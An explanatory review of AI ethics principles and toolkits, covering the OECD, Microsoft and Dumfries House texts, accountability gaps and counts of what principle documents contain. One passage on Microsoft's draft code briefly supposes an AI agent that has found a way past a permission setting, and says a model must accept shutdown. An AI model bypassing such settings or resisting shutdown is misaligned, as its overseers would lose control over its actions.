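# What AI principles and toolkits leave out, and why principles alone do not make practice accountable

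## What AI principles and toolkits are, and what they are meant to do

AI principles are published statements of the values that an organisation or government believes artificial intelligence should respect, such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. There is usually no penalty for breaching them. Governments, international bodies, companies, professional associations and churches have issued hundreds of them, most since about 2016. Toolkits, which developed over the same period, are software, checklists, questionnaires and guides meant to help people apply AI principles in their work.

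Toolkits are meant for practitioners, the people who design, build, buy, test or manage AI systems as part of their jobs. Most practitioners work for either a developer, which builds the system, or a deployer, which puts it to use on people. A hospital that buys a triage program from a software firm is the program's deployer. Affected people are those the system has effects on, whether or not they use it. For example, a program may rank a job applicant's CV without the applicant ever learning that the program exists.

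The "principle-practice gap" is the common name for the difference between AI principles and how organisations act. The term groups together quite different situations. A company may publish a principle and forget it. Another may try hard to follow the same principle and fail because nobody has told its engineers what a fair lending model would look like. A company can also do everything its principles literally require and still harm people whom the drafters never had in mind.

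### Principles for governments: the OECD

The best-known intergovernmental text is the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy. Its Council adopted the principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. More than fifty experts from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work, and the member governments settled the wording.

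The text contains five policy recommendations for governments, such as funding research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. It also sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's life, from design to operation. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The 2024 revision added a reference to misinformation, gave more weight to the environment, and included a new provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

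Breaching the OECD Recommendation carries no legal penalty. The Recommendation is a political commitment by the governments that adhere to it (47 at the time of the revision, counting the European Union), and the OECD reports from time to time on what they have done about it. Five of the ten provisions are about companies' conduct, but companies do not adhere to the Recommendation, so a firm that builds a discriminatory system has not broken a commitment to the OECD.

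The G20 endorsed a version of the OECD principles within weeks, and the EU's AI Act, a binding law, defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. Officials often present such principles as a complement to law. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the G7's principles and voluntary code for AI developers as complementing the binding rules that the EU was then finalising.

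### Principles a company writes for itself

Microsoft published six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each has a short explanation, such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly" for fairness. Microsoft wrote the principles, and its own staff have to act on them.

Microsoft later expanded its six principles into an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and made the second version public in June 2022. The Standard has seventeen goals, each with requirements for the team building a system. The fairness goals, for example, require a team to identify which demographic groups its system might serve worse than others and to evaluate the system for those groups. An employee who skips this step may have to answer to a manager, but a person treated unfairly by a Microsoft product cannot invoke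 the Standard against the company.

In the United States, however, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise may count as deception if it was specific enough. A promise to delete recordings after thirty days is specific enough, but it would be much harder to build a case on a promise to treat all people fairly.

### The Dumfries House Principles

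The newest prominent set of principles shows how hard it can be to establish what a company has agreed to. On 17 September 2026, King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland. The Next Web had reported in *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* that about thirty senior industry figures were expected. D'Cruz (2026) adds in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, on the house's website, that civil society and government were also represented. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then ran further confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December.

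Some of the ten headings express hopes for the technology. The drafters hold that AI drives human progress and that it can and should widen access to fulfilling work and education. Other headings set limits on how people build and use AI: prudence at the frontier, service to human beings and the environment, fair sharing of burdens as well as benefits, and systems that are "safe, honest, and transparent by design". One heading extends all of this to the physical world. The two that directly concern accountability are that power should not be unaccountable and that "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate".

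Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer that relays reporting by Politico, describes more concrete "practical implications" attached to each principle. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security. Others concern the manipulation of children and vulnerable adults, and data centres built without involving nearby communities.

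It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The drafting body's announcement, The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), does not list any signatories. It refers to people "who have contributed to the development of the Principles", including participants from those five companies and Amazon, and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming the text. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) cites a newsletter's report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". This account is third-hand, but it fits the announcement better than LaCasse's description does. It is safest to conclude that employees of these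 companies helped to write the principles and that at least one company has publicly welcomed them.

Nobody appears to check compliance. The foundation's stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. Its announcement includes no monitoring body, reporting duty, deadline or penalty. In remarks carried by ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" but did not assign the job to anyone. Thesis9 sees the text's value as indirect, because if a company that welcomed it later removes every route to a human appeal, campaigners, journalists and regulators have something definite to quote back.

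A voluntary commitment is more specific than a principle. It is a company's public promise to do a particular thing, which no law obliges it to keep. LaCasse describes one from the same week. AI developers had agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House in September 2026, and in December the two sides added dates. Companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. No one has announced what happens to a company that misses a date. Still, an outsider can check whether a committee exists on 31 January, and no one can check a principle such as "prudence at the frontier" in this way.

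### Toolkits

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Dumfries text in the Ditchley announcement and said it was up to engineers to turn it into responsible practice. That would take clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring as the system changes, and a way to intervene when something goes wrong. People usually try to meet these needs with toolkits, which come in several forms.

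Fairlearn, an open-source software library that began at Microsoft, computes fairness measures, which compare a system's outputs for different groups. Suppose an employer's screening program considers 200 men and 200 women, and selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Fairlearn can report this ratio and can also adjust a model to narrow the difference. The user still has to decide which groups to compare, whether 0.6 is acceptable, and what to do for the women the program has already turned away.

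A process framework sets out steps for an organisation to follow. One widely used for safety is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. It groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers assigning responsibilities and setting policy. "Map" covers working out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. "Measure" covers testing for those harms, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat, how to treat them, and whether to go ahead with the system. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation chooses how much risk it will tolerate.

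The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, publishes guidance on AI that explains, among other things, when it is lawful to use personal data to train a model and how an attacker might later extract that data. The law behind the guidance is binding, so a developer that ignores the advice risks a penalty under that law. There are also software tools for privacy, such as Opacus, a library from Meta for training models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals.

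Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a questionnaire to make datasets more transparent in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. Whoever creates a dataset answers questions about why they made it, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses would be unwise. A model card documents a finished model in a similar way, and both depend on the person filling them in to answer candidly.

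Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scoring tool, a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate a decision about people. Points for the stakes of the decision, the data and the design add up to a raw score. Strong enough safeguards lower that score, and the result places the system at one of four impact levels. Under the government directive behind the tool, as first issued in 2019, a human had to make the final decision when a system was at either of the two highest levels. Unlike most other toolkits, this one produces a score that changes what the department is allowed to do, because a separate rule attaches duties to it.

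### What accountability consists of

Almost every set of AI principles includes "accountability", often with little indication of what it involves. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave an influential definition of it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to demand answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. We can apply Microsoft's sentence, "AI systems should treat all people fairly", to the screening program above.

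- The actor: the sentence has no person or organisation in it. Its subject is "AI systems", and a system cannot owe anyone an explanation. Since Microsoft published the sentence, readers may infer that Microsoft answers for what it builds. That leaves out an employer who buys a program and picks the cut-off score.
- The forum: missing. It could be the rejected applicant, a court, a regulator, a review board inside the company or a newspaper, and these would ask very different questions.
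- The duty to explain: missing. Nobody has to disclose the ratio of 0.6, or even compute it.
- The judgement: half there. "Fairly" gives a forum its topic but no standard. One observer may call the program unfair because it passes fewer women, and another may call it fair because it predicts job performance equally well for both sexes.
- The consequence: missing. This includes any remedy, meaning what a harmed person can obtain: a correction, an appeal, compensation or an end to the harm.

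The sentence therefore supplies half of one of the five parts. Other principles do somewhat better. The OECD's accountability principle includes an actor and calls for records that would let someone trace how a system reached its output, which partly covers the duty to explain. The human appeal in the Dumfries text comes close to being both a forum and a remedy, although no one is obliged to provide that appeal.

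Blaming the sentence alone for these gaps would be unfair, because constitutions also state values in a line or two and leave the courts and procedures to other provisions. But something else has to fill the gaps, such as a law, a contract, an internal rulebook or a regulator. Publicity can do so only weakly. A newspaper that quotes a company's principles against it is a kind of forum, and embarrassment is a consequence, but the company can always refuse to answer.

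### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the gap between AI principles and practice using methods suited to different questions. Philosophical and legal argument can establish whether a general principle could settle a practical choice even if everyone were sincere. Counts of texts show what the documents contain and who wrote them, but not whether anyone acted on them. Research with affected people identifies concerns that the drafters missed, and reviews of toolkits identify tasks and users that the toolkits overlook. Technical tests examine whether a fairness measure, an explanation method or a privacy tool does what its makers intend, usually outside any workplace. Only an experiment with a comparison group can isolate the effect of a code or tool on a practitioner's decision, and the task is often artificial. Interviews and surveys record the obstacles that practitioners report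 in their jobs. Compliance checks compare a specific promise or rule with an organisation's observable actions. Case histories trace what happened when a principle conflicted with money, deadlines or a powerful customer, but they don't establish how typical that conflict was.

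## Arguments about whether principles can guide practice at all

Much of the theoretical debate about AI principles concerns medicine, the best-studied case of a profession that tries to work by ethical principles. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four for doctors and medical researchers: respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good, and act justly. Under their approach, known as principlism, a doctor or an ethics committee still has to work out what each principle requires in a particular case and weigh it against the others. Many sets of AI principles resemble these four. In 2019, for example, the European Commission's expert group on AI chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

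Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance between AI principles and medical ones is misleading, because AI development lacks four things that make medicine's principles work: common aims and duties to the person served, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

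### The comparison with medicine

A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, even if doctors disagree about what health is. The law strengthens this shared aim by making the doctor a fiduciary, someone who must act in the best interests of a person who depends on their expertise. Patients need that protection because they often cannot tell whether a proposed operation suits them, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on conversational agents, points out. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells software for scoring criminal defendants, for example, owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the defendant is not even its customer. Mittelstadt concludes that developers and the public compete over ethical decisions where a doctor and a patient would cooperate. He acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies need money too, but argues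 that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients, while AI companies face such rules only in some areas, such as data protection.

Medicine's professional standards developed partly in response to its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, emphasised the doctor's duty to do what the doctor thought best, and later versions gave patients much more say. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The study led to a 1974 law on research and to the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on people. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They may never meet the people their systems affect, and a bad result is hard to trace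 to a single decision because so many developers work on one system.

Few doctors reason directly from "do no harm" at the bedside. They follow hospital policies and precedents, and a review committee takes the difficult cases. An AI team has to translate principles into practice for itself. It might go from "fairness" to "the hiring test should not disadvantage disabled applicants", and from there to "applicants may ask for extra time". Each step involves a new choice about values. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on fairness does not justify the later steps, since someone can accept fairness and still object to the extra time. Methods for bringing values into design existed when he wrote, but mostly academics had tried them, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to skip them.

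Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, have since proposed a three-step method for defence. An independent ethics board decides how finely to divide a system's life cycle, then interprets the principles to arrive at specific criteria. This meets part of the objection, but Mittelstadt found no method with a record of working in real development, and a proposal cannot supply that record.

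The last difference is the penalty for breaking the rules. A negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and their licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two largest professional bodies in computing, can only expel a member, who can still write software. Mittelstadt therefore recommends licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wants binding accountability structures, case studies of commercial systems, and scrutiny of business models as well as individual engineers. Finally, he calls for acceptance that ethics is a continuing process with no technical fix.

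Part of Mittelstadt's 2019 argument is now out of date. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and backs them with fines, so it is no longer true that AI development in general escapes legal accountability. But the Act does not make a developer the fiduciary of the people its system scores, and the argument about common aims is as strong as it was in 2019.

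The comparison with medicine also makes it hard to say how much each support contributes, because medicine has its principles and all four supports together. Not all of the supports came before the principles, either. In 1981, American regulators rewrote the federal rules for research on people to reflect the principles in the Belmont Report, so those principles helped create the enforcement they later relied on.

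### When people agree on a word

Philosophers call fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people can sincerely disagree about what it is because their moral and political beliefs differ. For example, two banks might both promise fair lending. One might remove sex and ethnicity from its data and apply the same cut-off score to everyone. The other might compare approval rates and lower the cut-off for a group whose scores are low because banks refused its members credit in the past. Each bank could call the other unfair, yet both could sign the same statement of AI principles. Mittelstadt warns against assuming that those who sign the same principles agree on what to do.

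Defenders of principles reply, with good reason, that a general word such as "fairness" is sometimes the right one. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay at different rates and the bank's predictions are imperfect. It would be reasonable to want a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in both groups, and to want the bank to reject the same share of good borrowers and accept the same share of bad ones in each. No scoring system can meet all three conditions at once. A principle that fixed one measure of fairness for every use would therefore be wrong in some cases. A better guideline would require each developer to choose a measure, test the system against it and publish the choice. Similarly, a guideline on privacy can borrow a definition from data protection law or adopt the strictest of the competing definitions.

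Publishing the choice helps a customer who can go to another bank. It helps a job applicant much less, because the applicant can't choose the program that screens their CV.

Two principles can also conflict when everyone agrees on what they mean. Suppose an employer wants to know whether its screening program is unfair to disabled applicants. It has to ask applicants about their disabilities, but respect for privacy is a reason not to collect health information. The obvious compromise is to make the question optional. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them disabled, and the program selects 270 of the 900 others (30%) and 15 of the 100 disabled applicants (15%). The impact ratio is 15% divided by 30%, or 0.5. But only 40 disabled applicants answer the question, mainly those whose disabilities make the least difference to the program, and it selects 10 of them (25%). The employer counts everyone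 else as not disabled, finds that the program selected 275 of those 960 people (about 29%), and calculates a ratio of 0.87. The program now looks almost fair because the disabled applicants it disadvantages most did not disclose their disabilities.

Microsoft lists its principles without ranking them, so an engineer who consults them learns that fairness and privacy both matter, but not which should take priority when they conflict. Mittelstadt notes that no hierarchy of principles is universally accepted, and companies have faced conflicts between privacy and safety without one.

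Microsoft has since tried a ranking for a different kind of conflict. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct places human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft released the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026, and it is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It sets behavioural limits for the models that Microsoft builds in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To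 Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

This ordering settles some cases. If a permission setting keeps an AI agent from a file it needs, the agent should stop, even if it has found a way past the setting. The ordering does not help the employer with the optional question, because people are in control whichever way the employer decides.

A fixed ranking would be hard to extend to every principle. In healthcare, an accurate result may matter more than one that staff can explain, but police officers have to justify how they treat a suspect, so for them the explanation may matter more. Some guidelines therefore require the developer to weigh accuracy against explainability for each use. That is probably the most a general document can do, and it leaves the developer to judge its own decision unless somebody outside can challenge it.

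### The charge that principles are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He gives the Montreal principles as an example of meaningless ones, because they say AI should promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures". Information technology helps people communicate and trade, but it also adds to the carbon emissions that harm other creatures, so the same product can both satisfy and violate the principle. "Sustainability" is vaguer still, and Munn observes that even the oil and gas industry uses the term to promote AI.

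Munn uses "isolated" to mean that the industry and the universities that supply its engineers largely ignore ethics, so a code for one product comes too late to change much. His evidence includes a survey of more than 200 women with at least ten years' experience in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. He also cites research on computing degrees that found little teaching of ethics, some of it left to the last few sessions if there was time. The survey is good evidence of how the industry has treated women, but Munn would need other evidence to establish his inference that the same culture produces harmful AI systems.

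Principles have no force because breaking them carries no penalty. Munn mentions the external council Google announced in 2019, which could review the company's AI projects but not stop them. He and Mittelstadt worry that companies use principles to delay regulation, since a public commitment to ethics gives legislators a reason to wait. This is usually called "ethics washing".

Defenders of principles answer that the lack of penalties is a fault in the institutions around the principles and can be fixed there. A legislature can attach penalties, or a company can make a legally binding declaration that it follows a certain guideline. They point to the CE mark, which manufacturers of many kinds of product use to certify for themselves that a product meets European standards. But the mark works partly because the authorities can take a falsely marked toy off the market. The example therefore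 supports Mittelstadt's view, that principles need enforcement, at least as much as it supports the defenders' view.

Munn's most serious charge is that principles are a "dangerous distraction" because they use up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. This is the weakest part of his case, because he assumes that resources are fixed and doesn't estimate what principles cost or show that companies would have spent the money on anything better. He recommends work on "AI justice", which would look at who holds power over AI and involve groups that companies seldom consult, such as children and migrants, as well as narrower work on accuracy and auditing, including datasheets and model cards. But many guidelines already call for consultation, documentation and audits, so these are hardly alternatives to principles. The narrower work also presupposes some principle, since datasheets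 include a question about consent because their designers thought consent mattered.

Another defence of principles is that they change professional culture. Doctors once assumed that they knew best. Respect for the patient's autonomy was too general a principle to determine what a doctor should say in a consultation, but it changed what doctors saw as part of their job. A doctor who believes in it will check that a patient has understood the options rather than just collect a signature on the consent form. AI rules cannot cover every decision either, and staff who resent a rule tend to do the minimum. On this view, principles prepare engineers to take regulation seriously, and nobody should expect them to replace it.

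Only evidence can settle whether this happens in AI companies, how many companies publish principles to hold off a law, and whether a vague principle is better than none. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of unethical decisions at work, which found that codes had no discernible effect merely by existing and helped only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. He also cites an experiment in which the ACM's code of ethics made little difference to programmers' decisions. The meta-analysis suggests that publishing a principle is not enough, but it fits the defenders' claim that principles and enforcement work better together.

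### Explaining the gap, or denying it

The gap between AI principles and practice may have causes other than bad faith. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, prefer a more charitable reading, in which a company is made up of people with competing aims, some of whom sincerely want the principles to work. They offer five explanations for the gap, which can all be true at once.

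- AI's effects are complex. Engineers tend to think about one product and the physical harm it might do, while harms such as political polarisation come from many systems acting together over years.
- Responsibility falls between "many hands". Engineers expect managers or lawyers to consider the wider effects, managers concentrate on revenue, and the ethicist may be an adviser without a real say.
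- The disciplines talk past each other. A social scientist may explain at length why justice is politically contested, but the engineer still has to put some measure of it into the software.
- There are too many tools. Schiff and colleagues cite a review that found 106 tools and methods, many of them without practical instructions, and little testing to show which ones work.
- Organisations' own processes and norms get in the way.

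The problem of many hands bears most directly on accountability, because people cannot demand an explanation until they know who must give one. To address it, the paper recommends impact assessment. A team examines a system's likely effects on people's well-being, involves those people in the assessment, and repeats it as the system changes. The paper's example, AI for restoring forests, can show how such an assessment would work, but one example cannot show whether it leads to better systems.

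Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think the problem is partly the metaphor of a gap between principles and practice. Researchers have tried to bridge this gap with many toolkits and guidelines, but the trouble persists. Ruster and Davis argue that the image of a bridged gap suggests separation (principles on one side and practice on the other), linearity (people cross from principles to practice) and stasis (neither side moves). They found none of these features in their fieldwork with three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were reworking their principles and practices at the time. Principles and practices were already mixed together, influence did not run in only one direction, and the organisations' values changed with time and circumstances.

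This usefully corrects the idea that a company finishes its principles before applying them. But three startups that were actively working on their principles are not much like a large corporation, where one department may write the principles and thousands of engineers in other departments receive them. Accountability is also harder if a company's values change with its work, because an outsider who wants to hold the company to those values needs to know which version applied on the day of the harm.

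### From principles to due diligence

Another defence is that principles are an early stage of something firmer. The OECD's AI Principles are an example. When ministers adopted the 2024 revision, they also instructed an OECD committee to produce practical guidance on carrying it out. The OECD published the resulting *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

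Due diligence here means that a company looks for the harm it might cause and deals with it. The guidance sets out six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent and reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, when appropriate.

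The steps apply along the whole supply chain, from the workers who label training data to the business that uses the finished system. A company cannot address every harm at once, so it starts with the most severe and most likely. The OECD sees the guidance as filling gaps in other frameworks on consulting the people affected and on remedy, the part that AI principles most often leave out.

The guidance is still voluntary, but it is connected to a forum of sorts. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must run national contact points, which hear complaints from unions, communities and others. A contact point can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it can't fine anyone. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance does not identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment,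 but still considers it useful.

In Europe, principles came before a binding law on AI. The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act became law in 2024. So the principles did not prevent regulation there, but it is impossible to tell from one sequence of events whether they sped it up or slowed it down.

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying less on new principles and more on human rights standards. Treaties already list the interests that a company might damage, such as privacy, health, equality before the law and fair working conditions, and courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting them. A company that starts from this list is less likely to overlook a kind of harm than one that writes its own. The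 paper takes its method from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which judge the severity of a harm by its scope (how many people it affects), scale (how grave it is) and remediability (how far anyone can put it right).

Suppose a welfare agency finds three faults in its AI systems. A chatbot has given 50,000 people the wrong opening hours, a leak has exposed the bank details of 5,000, and a fraud detector has wrongly stopped payments to 300, some of whom have lost their homes. The fraud detector comes first, although it has affected the fewest people, because back payments do not return a family to its home. The chatbot's fault has the widest scope, but a wasted journey is a small harm and the agency can correct the hours in minutes. The agency cannot excuse the fraud detector by pointing to 100,000 claimants who now get their money sooner, because under the UN principles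 benefits to some people do not offset harm to others. The three criteria do not add up to a score, and somebody could reasonably argue for putting the leak first if thieves had begun to empty the accounts. That argument would at least be about specific harms, which is an improvement on asking whether the agency has been "fair".

Most of the other recommendations are about process. Framework writers should distinguish broad procedures from detailed technical rules, assess risks continuously, use established reporting standards, and consider risks and benefits together. Companies should cooperate on risks that no single firm can control and invest in skilled consultation, especially outside the United States and Europe. Ordinary risk management also needs to change so that a review can end in a decision not to launch a product.

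Four of the five authors worked at Google when they contributed to the paper, which is relevant to how its recommendations are read. The advice about not launching goes against a developer's commercial interest. The advice that regulators should not control consultation too closely suits a developer well, though the authors have a real argument for it, that people speak less freely when they know others will scrutinise the record for years. The authors selected all ten points by a "repetition test", keeping the advice that experts with long practical experience found themselves repeating. This test identifies what experienced people believe, which may include advice that nobody has checked. Human rights do not remove the need for ranking either. The authors acknowledge that privacy, safety and freedom of expression can conflict, and that the right answer may differ from place to place.

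## Counts of what principle documents say and who wrote them

A set of AI principles can direct practitioners' attention only to the values it includes. Four studies from 2019 to 2023 provide the main evidence of which values AI principles include. All four used content analysis, in which researchers collect documents, label relevant passages and count the labels.

### How researchers count values

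For several years the largest count was by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They went through four web pages that list AI principles, ran six Google searches for phrases such as "ethical AI", and followed the references in each document to others. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and by 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to these texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the labels into thirteen categories and merged the closest ones, which left eleven.

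The totals depend heavily on how broad each category is. "Justice and fairness", for example, includes bias, equality, accessibility, redress and remedy. Counting by document also gives every text the same weight, whatever its length. A company's one-line promise to treat people fairly adds one to the category, and so does the Toronto Declaration, in which Amnesty International and Access Now explain at length what discrimination means in international law. In the sample in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), Microsoft's principles ran to 75 words, while a text from the engineers' association IEEE ran to 108,092.

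Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, compared 21 prominent documents in the first version of his paper (the journal version followed in 2020). He excluded texts with a purely national focus and most company policies. He counted a topic as covered only if the document spent at least a paragraph on it, except when the document was very short. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues sorted the contents of 36 documents into 47 principles under eight themes.

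*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the four studies. It covers 200 documents from 37 countries, which the team gathered starting from two public inventories. Team members divided up the reading, one person reviewed all the results, and they ended up with 17 categories. A value needed more than ten mentions across the sample to get its own category, so the team either merged rarer values into broader categories or left them out of the count.

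### The values that most documents share

No value appeared in all 84 of the documents that Jobin and colleagues read, but five appeared in more than half. Transparency was in 73 (87%), justice and fairness in 68 (81%), responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each (71%), and privacy in 47 (56%). Doing good, freedom and trust were less common, and sustainability (14 documents), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) were the least common.

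The other studies found that much the same principles were the most common. In Hagendorff's sample, privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 documents. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of theirs, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. Corrêa and colleagues also found reliability and safety among the most common principles, at 78%, and found the same top five in North America and Europe.

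The order of the values is more reliable than the percentages. Privacy appeared in 56% of the documents in one study and 97% in another, and the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their samples. Fjeld and colleagues and Hagendorff picked well-known documents, most of which try to cover the whole subject. Jobin and colleagues included any document that met their criteria, including narrower texts such as a statement on AI in radiology.

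Newer counts confirm the order, although they measure different things. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted individual mentions in the European Commission expert group's guidelines and in the AI Act, which is binding law. Transparency came first with 127, followed by privacy with 112 and accountability with 98, while sustainability came last with 33, about 6% of the total. The count used only seven categories, so it left out any value outside them.

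*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) pooled earlier reviews and arrived at the familiar core principles. It then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity because the pooled results did not contain them. Jobin and colleagues had counted all three, so the pooling probably dropped them by keeping only the dominant values from each review. A reader who relies on reviews of reviews could easily conclude that nobody had raised these values.

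The counts also group together documents that mean different things by the same word. Most documents make developers responsible for AI, but a few extend responsibility to users, and the British software company Sage extends it to algorithms. Fjeld and colleagues contrasted two documents that both count as being about privacy. A Chinese white paper of 2018 accepted that AI might collect more information than people had agreed to give, while an Indian government paper called for people to understand enough to give real consent. Companies that wrote about trust mostly wanted the public to trust AI more, while one document warned against trusting it too much.

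Most AI principle documents don't require anyone to act on the values they name. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents they reviewed as non-binding guidance, and only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a few did both). Even among documents from governments, which can make law, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Just 2% of the whole sample offered practical ways to apply the principles, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias.

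### Who wrote the documents

American organisations wrote 21 of the 84 documents in the 2019 count and British ones wrote 13, together about 40%. Jobin and colleagues found none from a country in Africa or South America, except where such countries took part through international bodies. The larger 2023 sample was only slightly different, with Western Europe, the United States and Canada producing 132 of the 200 documents, or two thirds. Latin America produced seven and Africa one. The pattern recurs in healthcare, where *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, a study of eight AI guidelines, found that two came from intergovernmental organisations and the other six from high-income countries.

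Some of this imbalance comes from the searches. Neither large study covered Chinese, Japanese, Hindi or Arabic, except in translation. Corrêa and colleagues found only 11 documents from China and one from India, and doubted that these numbers reflected how much people there had written. In 2019, China published about 102,000 AI research papers and the United States about 74,000. Corrêa and colleagues also noted that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy. The count leaves out any government that deals with AI through such a law but never publishes a list of principles.

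A country with no AI principles of its own may also have helped to write international ones. UNESCO's member states, most of them outside Europe and North America, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but a count by country doesn't include their part in it. Such a count also doesn't show what people outside the drafting countries think is missing, so researchers have to ask them directly.

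Companies and governments wrote similar numbers of documents. Jobin and colleagues counted 19 from companies, 18 from government agencies and one from a federation of trade unions. In the 2023 sample of 200 documents, companies and governments each wrote 24%, but in North America companies wrote 24 documents and governments wrote 12. IBM wrote five documents in the sample, more than all of Africa.

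Governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability, and civil society groups for fairness. Differences in their proposed remedies matter more for accountability. To make AI more transparent, companies mainly suggested technical solutions, while data protection authorities and non-profit organisations mainly suggested audits. An audit can let someone outside the company question it, but a technical solution usually lets the company decide what it reveals. Jobin and colleagues also found that 24 of the 84 documents addressed only the issuer's own members, staff or sector.

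### What the documents rarely mention

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, list labour rights, unemployment, autonomous weapons, lack of diversity and automated disinformation among the neglected issues. They suggest that this neglect may be a sign that ethics alone cannot solve such problems. However, the counts show only that drafters seldom addressed these issues, not that a principle about them would have failed.

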